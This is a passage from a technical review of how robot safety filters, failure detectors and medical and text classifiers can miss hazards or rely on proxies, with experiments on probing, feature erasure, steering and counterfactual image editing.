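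The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials with colour alone.

The colour filter's main fault was that it usually left the pan on the hotplate after taking over. On average it intervened when the wax was at about 69°C, slightly earlier than the two-camera filter at 71°C, although its timing varied much more. The world model's predictions help to explain why it left the pan there. When Kim and colleagues tested the model on recorded sequences of actions, 14.9% of its predictions were false alarms, compared with 0.4% for the two-camera model. In one example it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If lifting and waiting both look dangerous, the critic's scores give the filter little basis for lifting. Melted wax also keeps looking melted for a while after it leaves the heat, which may be why the model predicted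 danger from lifting.

The researchers built a simulation to isolate the problem. A small vehicle drives around a flat area with a hot disc in the middle, heating up on the disc and cooling elsewhere. It becomes unsafe when its heat passes 80% of the maximum. The thermal images show the heat as brightness. The colour images show no sign of heat while the vehicle is on the disc, but a vehicle that has overheated looks burnt once it leaves.

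Kim and colleagues started the vehicle on the disc, cool and at rest. The filter with thermal images accelerated the vehicle off the disc before it overheated. The filter with only colour images stopped it on the disc, where it overheated. The colour images show a burnt vehicle only when it is outside the disc, so stopping on the disc kept the failure from appearing in the images without preventing it. The researchers designed the images to make this possible, so the simulation shows how the fault can arise but gives little evidence of how common it is.

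They then tested a third filter on the real hotplate. It received only colour images, but during training its world model had to reconstruct the thermal image as well. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It intervened at about 67°C on average, with much more variation than the two-camera filter. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was, so it acted early.

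### How much the images revealed

Accuracy would have given a misleading picture of the colour camera. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y, using the bound

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P, Q)

H(Y) is again the uncertainty about the label. H(P, Q) is the average log loss of a linear probe that the researchers trained on the output of the world model's encoder. This loss is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The probe cannot remove more uncertainty than the image allows, so H(Y) − H(P, Q) is a lower bound on the image's information about the label. Dividing this difference by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes.

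If one image in ten shows overheated wax, for example, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. A probe that outputs a probability of 10% for every image also has a log loss of 0.47 bits, so its share is zero. With a threshold of 50%, it would label every image safe and be 90% accurate.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
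| Wax, thermal camera | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The thermal probe's two accuracy figures imply that at most about 13% of the wax test images were overheated, so a rule that called every image safe would have done at least as well as the colour probe's 87%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, would be 50% for that rule. The colour probe's 62.6% was hardly better, so this simpler measure would also have revealed the problem. The information measure separates the two cameras more sharply, partly because it penalises misplaced confidence.

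These estimates are based on little data. For the wax task, the researchers split 40 recorded trajectories into training, calibration and evaluation sets, with only four for evaluation. A low value can also mean that the information is present in a form a linear probe can't extract.

The measure also does not predict how a filter will behave. The colour-only encoder that had learned to reconstruct thermal images removed 0.15 of the uncertainty, no more than the ordinary colour encoder, yet its filter lifted the pan every time. The measure covers what an encoder records about the present state, but not whether the world model has learned what each action will do.

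### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and a trial counted as a failure if more than five grains spilled. A colour camera shows a spill once it has happened, which is why it scores 0.962 in the table, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, and the wax problem an estimation gap.

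Researchers trained two world models for a robot arm, one on colour images alone and the other on colour images and readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The training data came from 650 recorded movements, half of them with an empty bottle. The arm then tipped a full bottle 50 times. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a spill with a probability below 20%. The model with touch data did so only once.

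Not being able to see inside the bottle does not obviously explain such low estimates. Half the training bottles were full, so a model without that information might be expected to put the chance of a spill at a steep tilt closer to 50%. But a bottle that has already tilted a long way without spilling is more likely to be empty, and a model that had learned this would give its lowest estimates shortly before a late spill.

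Kim and colleagues compensated by changing the threshold. For each of the 50 spills, they took the model's highest predicted failure probability during the movement that caused it, then set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these values. This method, called conformal calibration, should miss at most about 12% of the movements that cause spills, as long as later spills resemble the first 50. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour model.

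In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let the robot pour 14% of the time, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials, while the colour filter allowed it in 18%. After calibration, the colour filter blocked enough of the harmful pours, but it still treated full and empty bottles almost alike.

### Missing from the sensors or ignored by the model

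The colour images showed little about the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle. The coin in CoinRun was in plain view, but the agent ignored it. A collapsed lung without a drain is usually visible to a radiologist even when a model misses it. Missing information and ignored information need different remedies, but they can look the same in ordinary testing because the model gets some dangerous cases wrong either way.

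Better-chosen training examples may correct a model that ignores a visible hazard, but colour photographs cannot supply a temperature that the camera did not record. To account for heat, developers need another sensor or a wide safety margin. They may also be tempted to use a proxy, such as how long a pan has been on the hotplate, which would work only while the heat setting stayed the same.

An encoder can also discard information about a hazard that the sensors detected. Encoders compress their input, and training one to reconstruct images or predict its own future representations doesn't specifically teach it to keep the details that matter for safety. If the encoder discards those details, a monitor that reads only its output lacks them, just as it would if a sensor were missing.

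### Two states with one representation

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, proved how bad this can get. Their example is a system with two variables:

rate of change of x₁ = u

rate of change of x₂ = b × x₁ − a × x₂

Here u is the control input, and a and b are constants. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so the representation is z = x₁. True safety is h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ × x₂, where ℓ is a positive constant, and the system is unsafe when h is negative. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself once it is above zero.

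Now take two starting states with x₁ = 0, and suppose the controller applies no input. In the first, x₂ is exactly 0 and stays there. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1, so with a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, the state's safety at time t is 1 − 0.05 × eᵗ.

| Time | Representation z | Control input u | True safety, first state | True safety, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
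| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −19.17 |

A monitor that reads z and u receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same output, even if it stores all its past inputs. A larger network or more training data would not change this. Checking the world model for errors doesn't help either, because its prediction that z will change at the rate u remains exactly right as the system becomes more unsafe.

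The argument applies only to monitors that use nothing but the encoder's output. A monitor with its own sensor for x₂ could measure it directly. The argument also requires x₂ to be perfectly hidden. If x₂ slightly affected x₁, so that x₁ changed at the rate u + c × x₂, a monitor could calculate x₂ as (rate of change of z − u) ÷ c. But when c is small, this calculation magnifies errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂.

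Mootz and colleagues also identified three cases in which a safety guarantee can survive the loss of information. In the first, safety doesn't depend on the discarded variable. In the second, the harm from that variable levels off. For example, if ℓ × x₂ is replaced with ℓ × tanh(x₂), the harm never exceeds ℓ however large x₂ becomes, so a filter can assume the worst and keep z below 1 − ℓ. In the third, the discarded variable itself stays within bounds, for example because it tends to settle down.

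In that case the researchers proved that

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

where φ(z) is the safety score that the filter calculates from the representation. D(z) is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state with the same representation, counting only states that the system can reach. The score φ(z) must not exceed the true safety of the reference state. Errors in the world model add a second margin, because they can let φ(z) itself drift below zero. That drift is at most the largest error in the predicted motion of z, multiplied by how steeply φ changes with z and divided by the rate at which the filter lets φ approach zero.

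Their numerical example has z fixed at 0.5, a filter score of 0.5, b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and x₂ starting no higher than 0.8. If a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so D is 0.4 and true safety is at least 0.1. If a = 0.25, x₂ can climb towards 2, D is 1, and true safety can fall towards −0.5 while the filter score stays at 0.5. The margin is finite in both cases, but it guarantees safety only if the filter's required score is higher than the margin. The margin for the wax is probably finite too, since a hotplate has a maximum temperature. But a filter that couldn't estimate the temperature might need a margin so wide that it never allowed the pan on the heat.

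Mootz and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track. Their encoder recorded the pole's angle and rotation but nothing about the cart. In two runs, the representation and the control input were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track at one end after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the same task and required half of them to keep the cart's position readable. This reduced the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where the cart is safest at 1 and leaves the track at 0. The world models' prediction errors did not reflect the improvement and were slightly larger on average for the better encoders. Behaviour in testing also showed little difference, because 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. These encoders received the true physical state as input,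 so it is uncertain how well one could estimate D for a model that works from camera images.

### Failure detectors and the length of an episode

Other danger predictors have access to too much information. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models fail often enough on unfamiliar tasks that researchers build detectors to warn when an attempt is going wrong. Researchers often test these detectors on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its simulator stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, and otherwise lets it run to a time limit.

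Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* how episode length can affect a detector's score. In their 500 episodes, the robot planned its movements a median of 13 times when it succeeded and 28 times when it failed. The number of planning steps alone predicted failure with an AUC of 1.000, but that number is available only at the end of the episode, when the outcome is already known.

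The researchers scored four detectors on these episodes. Three measure how much the planned movements change when someone rewords the instruction, slightly alters the camera image or adds noise inside the network. The fourth compares each new plan with the previous one. The researchers first used each detector's highest score from the whole episode, then only its scores from the first five planning steps, which every episode reached. The last column comes from a second run with an extra mug in the scene as a distraction.

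| What the detector compares | AUC, whole episode | AUC, first five steps | AUC, first five steps, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Plans for altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Plans with noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

A long episode gives a detector more chances to produce a high score. Even if the scores were independent random numbers, the highest of 28 would exceed the highest of 13 with probability 28/41, which gives an AUC of 0.68. Adding up the scores would make the problem worse, because the sum of 28 positive random numbers is almost always larger than the sum of 13. The memorised step counts in CoinRun were a related shortcut.

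The drop in the table probably overstates the leak, because cutting off an episode after five steps removes both the information about its length and everything that goes wrong later, such as a dropped object. The same problem arose with the sepsis models. The first run also had only 14 failures, too few to settle much. Every early-window confidence interval included 0.5, so Li and colleagues describe the result as underpowered, not as evidence that the detectors were useless.

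The second run had 51 failures in 500 episodes, and the researchers used it for a better comparison, borrowed from survival analysis. At planning step 12, for example, they considered only the episodes still running and tested whether the detector's scores so far separated those that would fail from those that would succeed. These episodes had all lasted equally long by then, so length could not help the detector, but it could still use evidence from after step five.

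By this test, disagreement between reworded instructions was slightly informative from the first step to the seventh, with AUCs of 0.598 to 0.620. The other detectors did no better than chance until about the eighth step. By about the twelfth, the two that had scored 1.000 on whole episodes in the first run reached 0.70 to 0.79. Those two were therefore detecting something about failure, but much less than their original scores suggested. The later figures are less certain because only 85 to 175 episodes were still running, many of them slow successes. The researchers did not correct for testing four detectors at many steps.

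Even the early signal would be hard to use, because over the first five steps, a threshold that caught 80% of the failures would also have raised a false alarm in 67.5% of the successful episodes. Elapsed time can also be useful evidence, since a robot still working after 25 steps on a task that usually takes 13 is probably in trouble, but a simple timer can detect that without a neural network.

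Li and colleagues did not audit published detectors, so their result does not show that anyone else's scores are inflated. At least one earlier paper, *SAFE* (2025), had dealt with the leak. It describes a detector that reads a robot model's internal representation, and it notes that a detector that only counted time would be perfect on LIBERO. Its evaluation there therefore uses each episode only up to the length of the shortest episode of the same task. With that correction, one version of the detector had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.80 on LIBERO tasks it had not trained on. It scored 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks in another simulator, where every episode runs for the full time whether or not the robot succeeds. On a real robot arm, also with fixed times, neither this detector nor any alternative scored above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks.

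## Tests that separate the hazard from its proxies

A robot monitor that only counts elapsed time can have the same AUC as one that detects a dropped object. Testing a model at an outside hospital, scoring subgroups separately or holding out whole datasets can reveal a problem but usually leaves several possible causes. To narrow them down, researchers examine the representation to see what the network encodes, or change something and measure the effect on the score to see what the output depends on.

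### Control tasks for probes

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes for many properties of language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that finding information in a network still requires careful interpretation. One difficulty is that a probe is itself a trained model, so with enough examples and flexibility it can work out a property that the network never computed.

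Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorising labels. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe had to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

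| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, even though all three probes score about equally in the first column. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second than on the first (31.4 versus 26.0).

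A high control score doesn't prove that the probe learned the labels without help from the representation, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and would have ranked as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. Because the labels depend on the word, they are easier to memorise when the representation identifies each word clearly.

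For danger predictors, a control that preserves a suspected proxy is probably more useful than fully random labels. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

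The same control would work for the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled from two hospitals. With the pneumonia labels shuffled within each hospital, a classifier could still reach an AUC of about 0.86 by recognising the hospital. That is a fairer baseline for the pooled model's 0.931 than the usual 0.5.

### Concept vectors built from a concept's companions

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in the representation. Researchers often treat this direction, called a concept activation vector, as the network's version of the property. The harmfulness and refusal directions in language models are examples of the same idea.

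Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well these vectors match the concepts they are named after. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, on the representations of a standard image-recognition network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it for each probe. On new pictures, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

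The researchers then built a deliberately misaligned probe for each object. To make one for horses, they ran the ordinary horse probe on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 from other pictures without horses. Its training pictures contained no horses, so it could learn only the features that had triggered the first probe's errors, which might be grass or hay. These misaligned probes still detected their objects with 74% accuracy on average.

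The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sinks and toilets. Some of this resemblance follows from the method, because the first probe chose the second one's examples. Some of the mistakes may also have shown some of the object's real features, as a picture of a cow would for horses. The accuracy figures are a more useful warning that a probe can detect an object fairly well without having learned from a single example of it.

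Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the misaligned vector's component from the ordinary vector. Images generated to match the original vector for cars contained a good deal of road and vegetation, while those generated from the corrected vector contained much less. Probes also picked up less of the background when they were trained with outlines showing the object's location. Neither method guarantees a vector that represents only the object, because things other than the background can accompany it.

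### A hazard that the network encodes and ignores

Even a perfect probe for the hazard would not settle whether the output uses it. Suppose a network's final representation x contains just two numbers, h and p. The first is 1 if the hazard is present and −1 if it is absent, and the second does the same for the proxy. The output layer computes

score = 0 × h + 1 × p

and the model warns when the score is positive. As in the earlier example, suppose the proxy matches the hazard in 95% of training cases. A probe can read h with 100% accuracy, while the model ignores h and is right 95% of the time.

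Erasure tests for use by removing one direction from the representation, as in the edit that blinded the CoinRun agent to saws. For a direction v of length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · v) × v

Setting v = (1, 0) erases the hazard by making h zero and leaves p unchanged, while v = (0, 1) erases the proxy.

| Case | Original score | Hazard erased | Proxy erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and proxy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
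| Hazard only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Proxy only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Erasing the hazard makes the probe useless but doesn't change any score, while erasing the proxy makes all the scores equal, so the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

Comparing counterfactual pairs gives the same answer without access to the representation. The "hazard only" and "neither" cases differ only in the hazard, and both score −1. The "hazard only" and "hazard and proxy" cases differ only in the proxy, and the score rises from −1 to 1. But each pair holds the other feature at a single value. Some models might respond to the hazard only when the proxy is absent, so a thorough test would vary the hazard both with and without the proxy.

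The erasure worked cleanly because we knew the directions. Researchers usually have to estimate them, often from the difference between group averages, as with the refusal direction. In the training data, the average of h is 1 for dangerous cases and −1 for safe ones, a difference of 2. The average of p is 0.9 for dangerous cases and −0.9 for safe ones, a difference of 1.8. The estimated hazard direction is therefore (2, 1.8), which contains nearly as much proxy as hazard. Erasing it reduces the gap between the average scores of dangerous and safe cases from 1.8 to zero. A researcher who saw that would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the hazard.

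If the proxy were equally common in the dangerous and safe cases in the data, the estimate would be (2, 0) and the mistake would disappear. The proof by He and colleagues about attributes and diagnoses indicates that a better formula can't fully replace data balanced this way.

### Erasing too much

Real properties often occupy many directions. The method in *Amnesic Probing* therefore trains a probe, erases the directions it used, trains another on what remains, and continues until a new probe does little better than guessing. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the combined operation as

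x′ = (I − R₀ − R₁ − … − Rₙ) x

where I leaves the vector unchanged and each R extracts the part of it that one probe relied on.

After enough rounds, this can damage the representation enough to hurt performance on any task. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it with two methods that remove less from the representation. Mean projection erases one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. They applied all three methods to BERT, a language model that predicts words, to erase information about each word's grammatical role. As a control, they also erased the same number of random directions.

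| Method | Projections | Accuracy with grammatical role erased | Accuracy with random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Repeated probes | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Random erasure harmed BERT even more than erasing grammatical roles did, so the fall to 8.7% is not strong evidence that BERT needs those roles. With the newer methods, random erasure did almost no harm, so the smaller losses from erasing grammatical roles are much better evidence.

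The researchers also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model after erasing them. If the erasure had removed only that information, performance should recover. Accuracy rose to about 97% after erasure with either newer method and 87% after erasure with repeated probes. Since 97% is higher than BERT's original accuracy, the labels apparently supplied more information than the erasure had removed, so this check may be somewhat too easy to pass.

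### Patient characteristics in chest X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used erasure to compare what models encode with what they use. They tested six foundation models on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital, with ten findings to detect and 24 patient characteristics to erase. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from it. They then trained a new classifier for each finding and measured how far its AUC dropped.

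A probe could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, the highest of any characteristic, but removing that information lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. A probe could identify whether a patient was Black or White with an AUC of 0.83, and removing that information caused a drop of 0.0015. Heart failure had a lower probe AUC, 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the statistical association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half the variation in these drops. For characteristics with yes-or-no labels, how well a probe could identify them explained less than an additional 1% of the variation.

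An audit that ranked these characteristics by probe accuracy would therefore have made sex its top concern. But we can't tell from the drops which characteristics are shortcuts. Heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid, which is one of the findings, so removing its traces probably removes some of the hazard too.

Training a new classifier after the erasure also changes what the test measures. In the two-number example, the original model relies entirely on the proxy p, but a new output layer trained without p could switch to h and become more accurate than the old one. The result would then wrongly suggest that the original model did not rely on p. A small drop in accuracy shows only that a classifier can manage without the erased information, so researchers testing whether a finished model uses that information should keep the model's output layer fixed.

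The erasure was only linear, so a more flexible probe could still identify sex and race from the altered representations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When the researchers erased five characteristics nonlinearly, erasing sex and race again had the least effect, though slightly more than before.

The models were also less accurate for some racial groups than for others, with an average AUC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst. Removing race from the six models tested narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. A difference in accuracy between groups is therefore weak evidence that a model uses group membership.

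### Swapping, steering and deleting features

Erasing a feature replaces it with a value that may never occur in practice. Activation swapping avoids this by using values from a real input. Researchers run the model on both members of a counterfactual pair, save part of the representation from the dangerous input, and insert it while the model processes the safe one. If the score rises to that of the dangerous input, the inserted part was enough to produce the difference. In the two-number example, inserting h changes nothing and inserting p raises the score from −1 to 1. The pairs must be well matched, because if the dangerous input also contains a proxy that the safe one lacks, the swap may transfer the proxy too. Swapping a whole late layer is uninformative because it transfers everything the output could use.

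Researchers can also test a concept vector by steering, which means adding a direction to the representation. They count how often a tiny step along the vector raises the score for a given class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their vector for dogs raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes, so the vector evidently had something to do with dogs. But any background features mixed into the vector would also have changed the scores, so steering cannot separate the concept from those features when the direction is badly chosen.

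Larger steering steps can also force a response that the model would never reach by itself. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but showing that it does so in normal use requires a test on ordinary inputs.

Sparse autoencoders provide ready-made features to delete, and if the warning score falls after a deletion, that is evidence that the network uses the feature. If the score doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues list duplicate features among the known faults of these autoencoders, and a network that loses one copy may rely on the other, much as the CoinRun agent still avoided most saws without its saw feature. Their survey also lists features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, so a researcher who has deleted a feature with a convincing name should check that it reappears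 after retraining.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Counterfactual editing changes the input, so it works even on a model whose internals are secret. It is easy to swap a side marker between two X-rays, but much harder to add a disease without changing anything else about the patient.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor for this purpose. It alters a chest X-ray to match a written request, such as one for a lung mass. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%).

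Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays from patients with no recorded findings, added one disease at a time, and measured how the scores of four published models changed. Each model should have raised its score for the added disease and left the others mostly unchanged, but scores for many other diseases rose. Even in Ark+, the least affected foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. They concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another, so a patient who shows signs of one disease gets higher scores for the rest.

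Some of those increases may have been correct. For most of the requests that didn't mention an enlarged heart, the radiologists still found one in 35% to 50% of the images. If a model's heart score rises after the editor adds a hernia, the heart may also look larger in the edited image. The editor learned from a hospital's X-rays, in which diseases often occur together, so it can reproduce the associations that the experiment is meant to separate. This explanation works less well for diseases medically unrelated to the requested one, which the radiologists seldom saw.

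The editor may also leave traces that people can't see but a network can detect. A sensible control would be to pass normal X-rays through the editor without adding a disease. If the scores rose anyway, the editing process would be responsible.

### Removing a pattern from a text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated a similar test for text classifiers. In the main task, a classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are much more common in contradictions in the standard training data for this task, but a model may or may not have learned to rely on them.

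Their system first has a language model propose patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then screens for patterns the classifier may rely on, using examples that contain the pattern but for which its usual label is wrong, such as pairs of sentences that contain "never" but don't contradict each other. If the classifier predicts a contradiction more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the counterfactual test.

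For that test, one language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The researchers then measure how much the predicted probability of the associated label falls. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

Of the ten patterns on the final list for the sentence task, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when this pattern was present, yet neither model relied on it. A strong association in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on a pattern, but it doesn't show that the model does.

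The system also examined a classifier of toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained identity terms, which the language model had proposed without seeing labels for them. In tests where a rewrite could remove several patterns at once, both classifiers relied on all ten. When each rewrite removed only one, the researchers confirmed that BERT relied on nine. Effects from joint rewrites are best read as upper limits, since removing one pattern also removes others.

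For sentiment in film reviews, the test found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could check, although words of praise and complaint were strongly associated with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because the classifier should read such words. But if a rewrite removes a word of complaint and keeps the review negative, it has to express the complaint in another way. The unchanged prediction suggests that the classifier can recognise the new wording, but doesn't mean that it ignores words of complaint.

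The researchers also tried LEACE as a remedy, using it to erase the directions of the verified patterns from BERT's representation. This lowered BERT's accuracy on the sentence task by about 15 percentage points. Since removing the patterns from the text did little collateral damage, the greater damage from erasing them in the representation suggests that the erased directions also carried information BERT needed.

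### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Some characteristics are both a legitimate clue and a possible shortcut. Older people have more heart and lung disease, so a model may be right to use age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested for harmful use of age by training several models that encode age to different degrees.

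One study added a second output to an X-ray network and trained it to predict the patient's age. A multiplier controlled this output's influence on the shared layers. Positive values strengthened the network's encoding of age, and negative values weakened it. Five training runs at each of 25 settings produced 125 models. For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a probe could predict age. They also measured unfairness as how much the model's detection and false-alarm rates varied with age. If models that encode less age information are consistently fairer, the original model's unfairness probably comes partly from using age as a shortcut.

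The table shows the correlation between the probe's error and the model's unfairness. A negative figure means that models that encoded less about age were fairer. The first three rows are for effusion (fluid around the lungs).

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
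| Effusion, age link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

Results from the strengthened and balanced datasets are good evidence that the test works, because the researchers had added or removed the shortcut themselves. The models trained on these datasets also show that how well a model encodes age does not determine how much its performance varies with age. Among models whose probes predicted age to within about nine years, performance varied by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the strengthened data, and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

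Brown and colleagues present acne as a case of unfairness without a shortcut. The models encoded age strongly and detected acne much less well in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. I find that conclusion less secure than the others because the acne result, −0.177, is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, although only the effusion result passed the usual significance threshold.

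The method needs a label for the suspected characteristic and enough computing power to train many models. It tests a training procedure, so it can't be applied to a single finished model, and it doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is. It would also miss a proxy that causes the same number of errors at every age.

### Proxies that nobody has named

Every test of use described so far requires someone to suspect a particular proxy first. Saliency maps seem to avoid this requirement, because a person can notice something unexpected in the highlighted pixels. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps on models with known faults. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone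 development. They confirmed that the network relied on the tag by adding it to other X-rays, which changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

In tagged images, four kinds of saliency map highlighted the tag for the network that relied on it. Their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal network, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a person could easily and wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign of the faulty network's reliance on it. They also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, which has no obvious edges to highlight.

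The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not fit for use) to 5 (definitely fit). People who had not heard about the possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanation methods. Among people who had heard about them, only those using concept vectors conclusively rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for saliency maps and 4 for no explanation.

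*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts. Even so, an explanation map is better for identifying possible shortcuts, such as side markers in COVID-19 X-rays, than for determining whether a model uses them.

Combining automatic shortcut detectors has limited benefit, because some give the same result whether or not a shortcut is present. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial representations. Three flagged a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none, and four never flagged one, however strong it was. Requiring at least seven detectors to flag a shortcut eliminated false positives in these tests. The toolkit defines a shortcut signal as information about a characteristic, such as sex, that remains in the representation after accounting for the diagnosis.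 A network that encodes sex but never uses it would therefore count as having a shortcut signal.

Unknown proxies are easier to find through their effects, by grouping a model's errors or testing the model on data from new sources. A language model can also propose candidates, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's system, but that system can only propose patterns that fit in a short program, which excludes most differences in topic or style.

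### Choosing a test

The table lists the tests by the question each can help answer. For the tests of use, "positive" means that the score or the model's fairness changed.

| Question | Test | Required data and access | What a positive result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation contain the hazard? | Linear probe with a control task | Hazard labels, plus control labels that preserve suspected proxies | That the output uses the hazard |
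| Does a concept vector detect more than the concept's companions? | Comparison with a probe trained on false positives | Examples of the concept and of near misses | That the vector is free of other correlated features |
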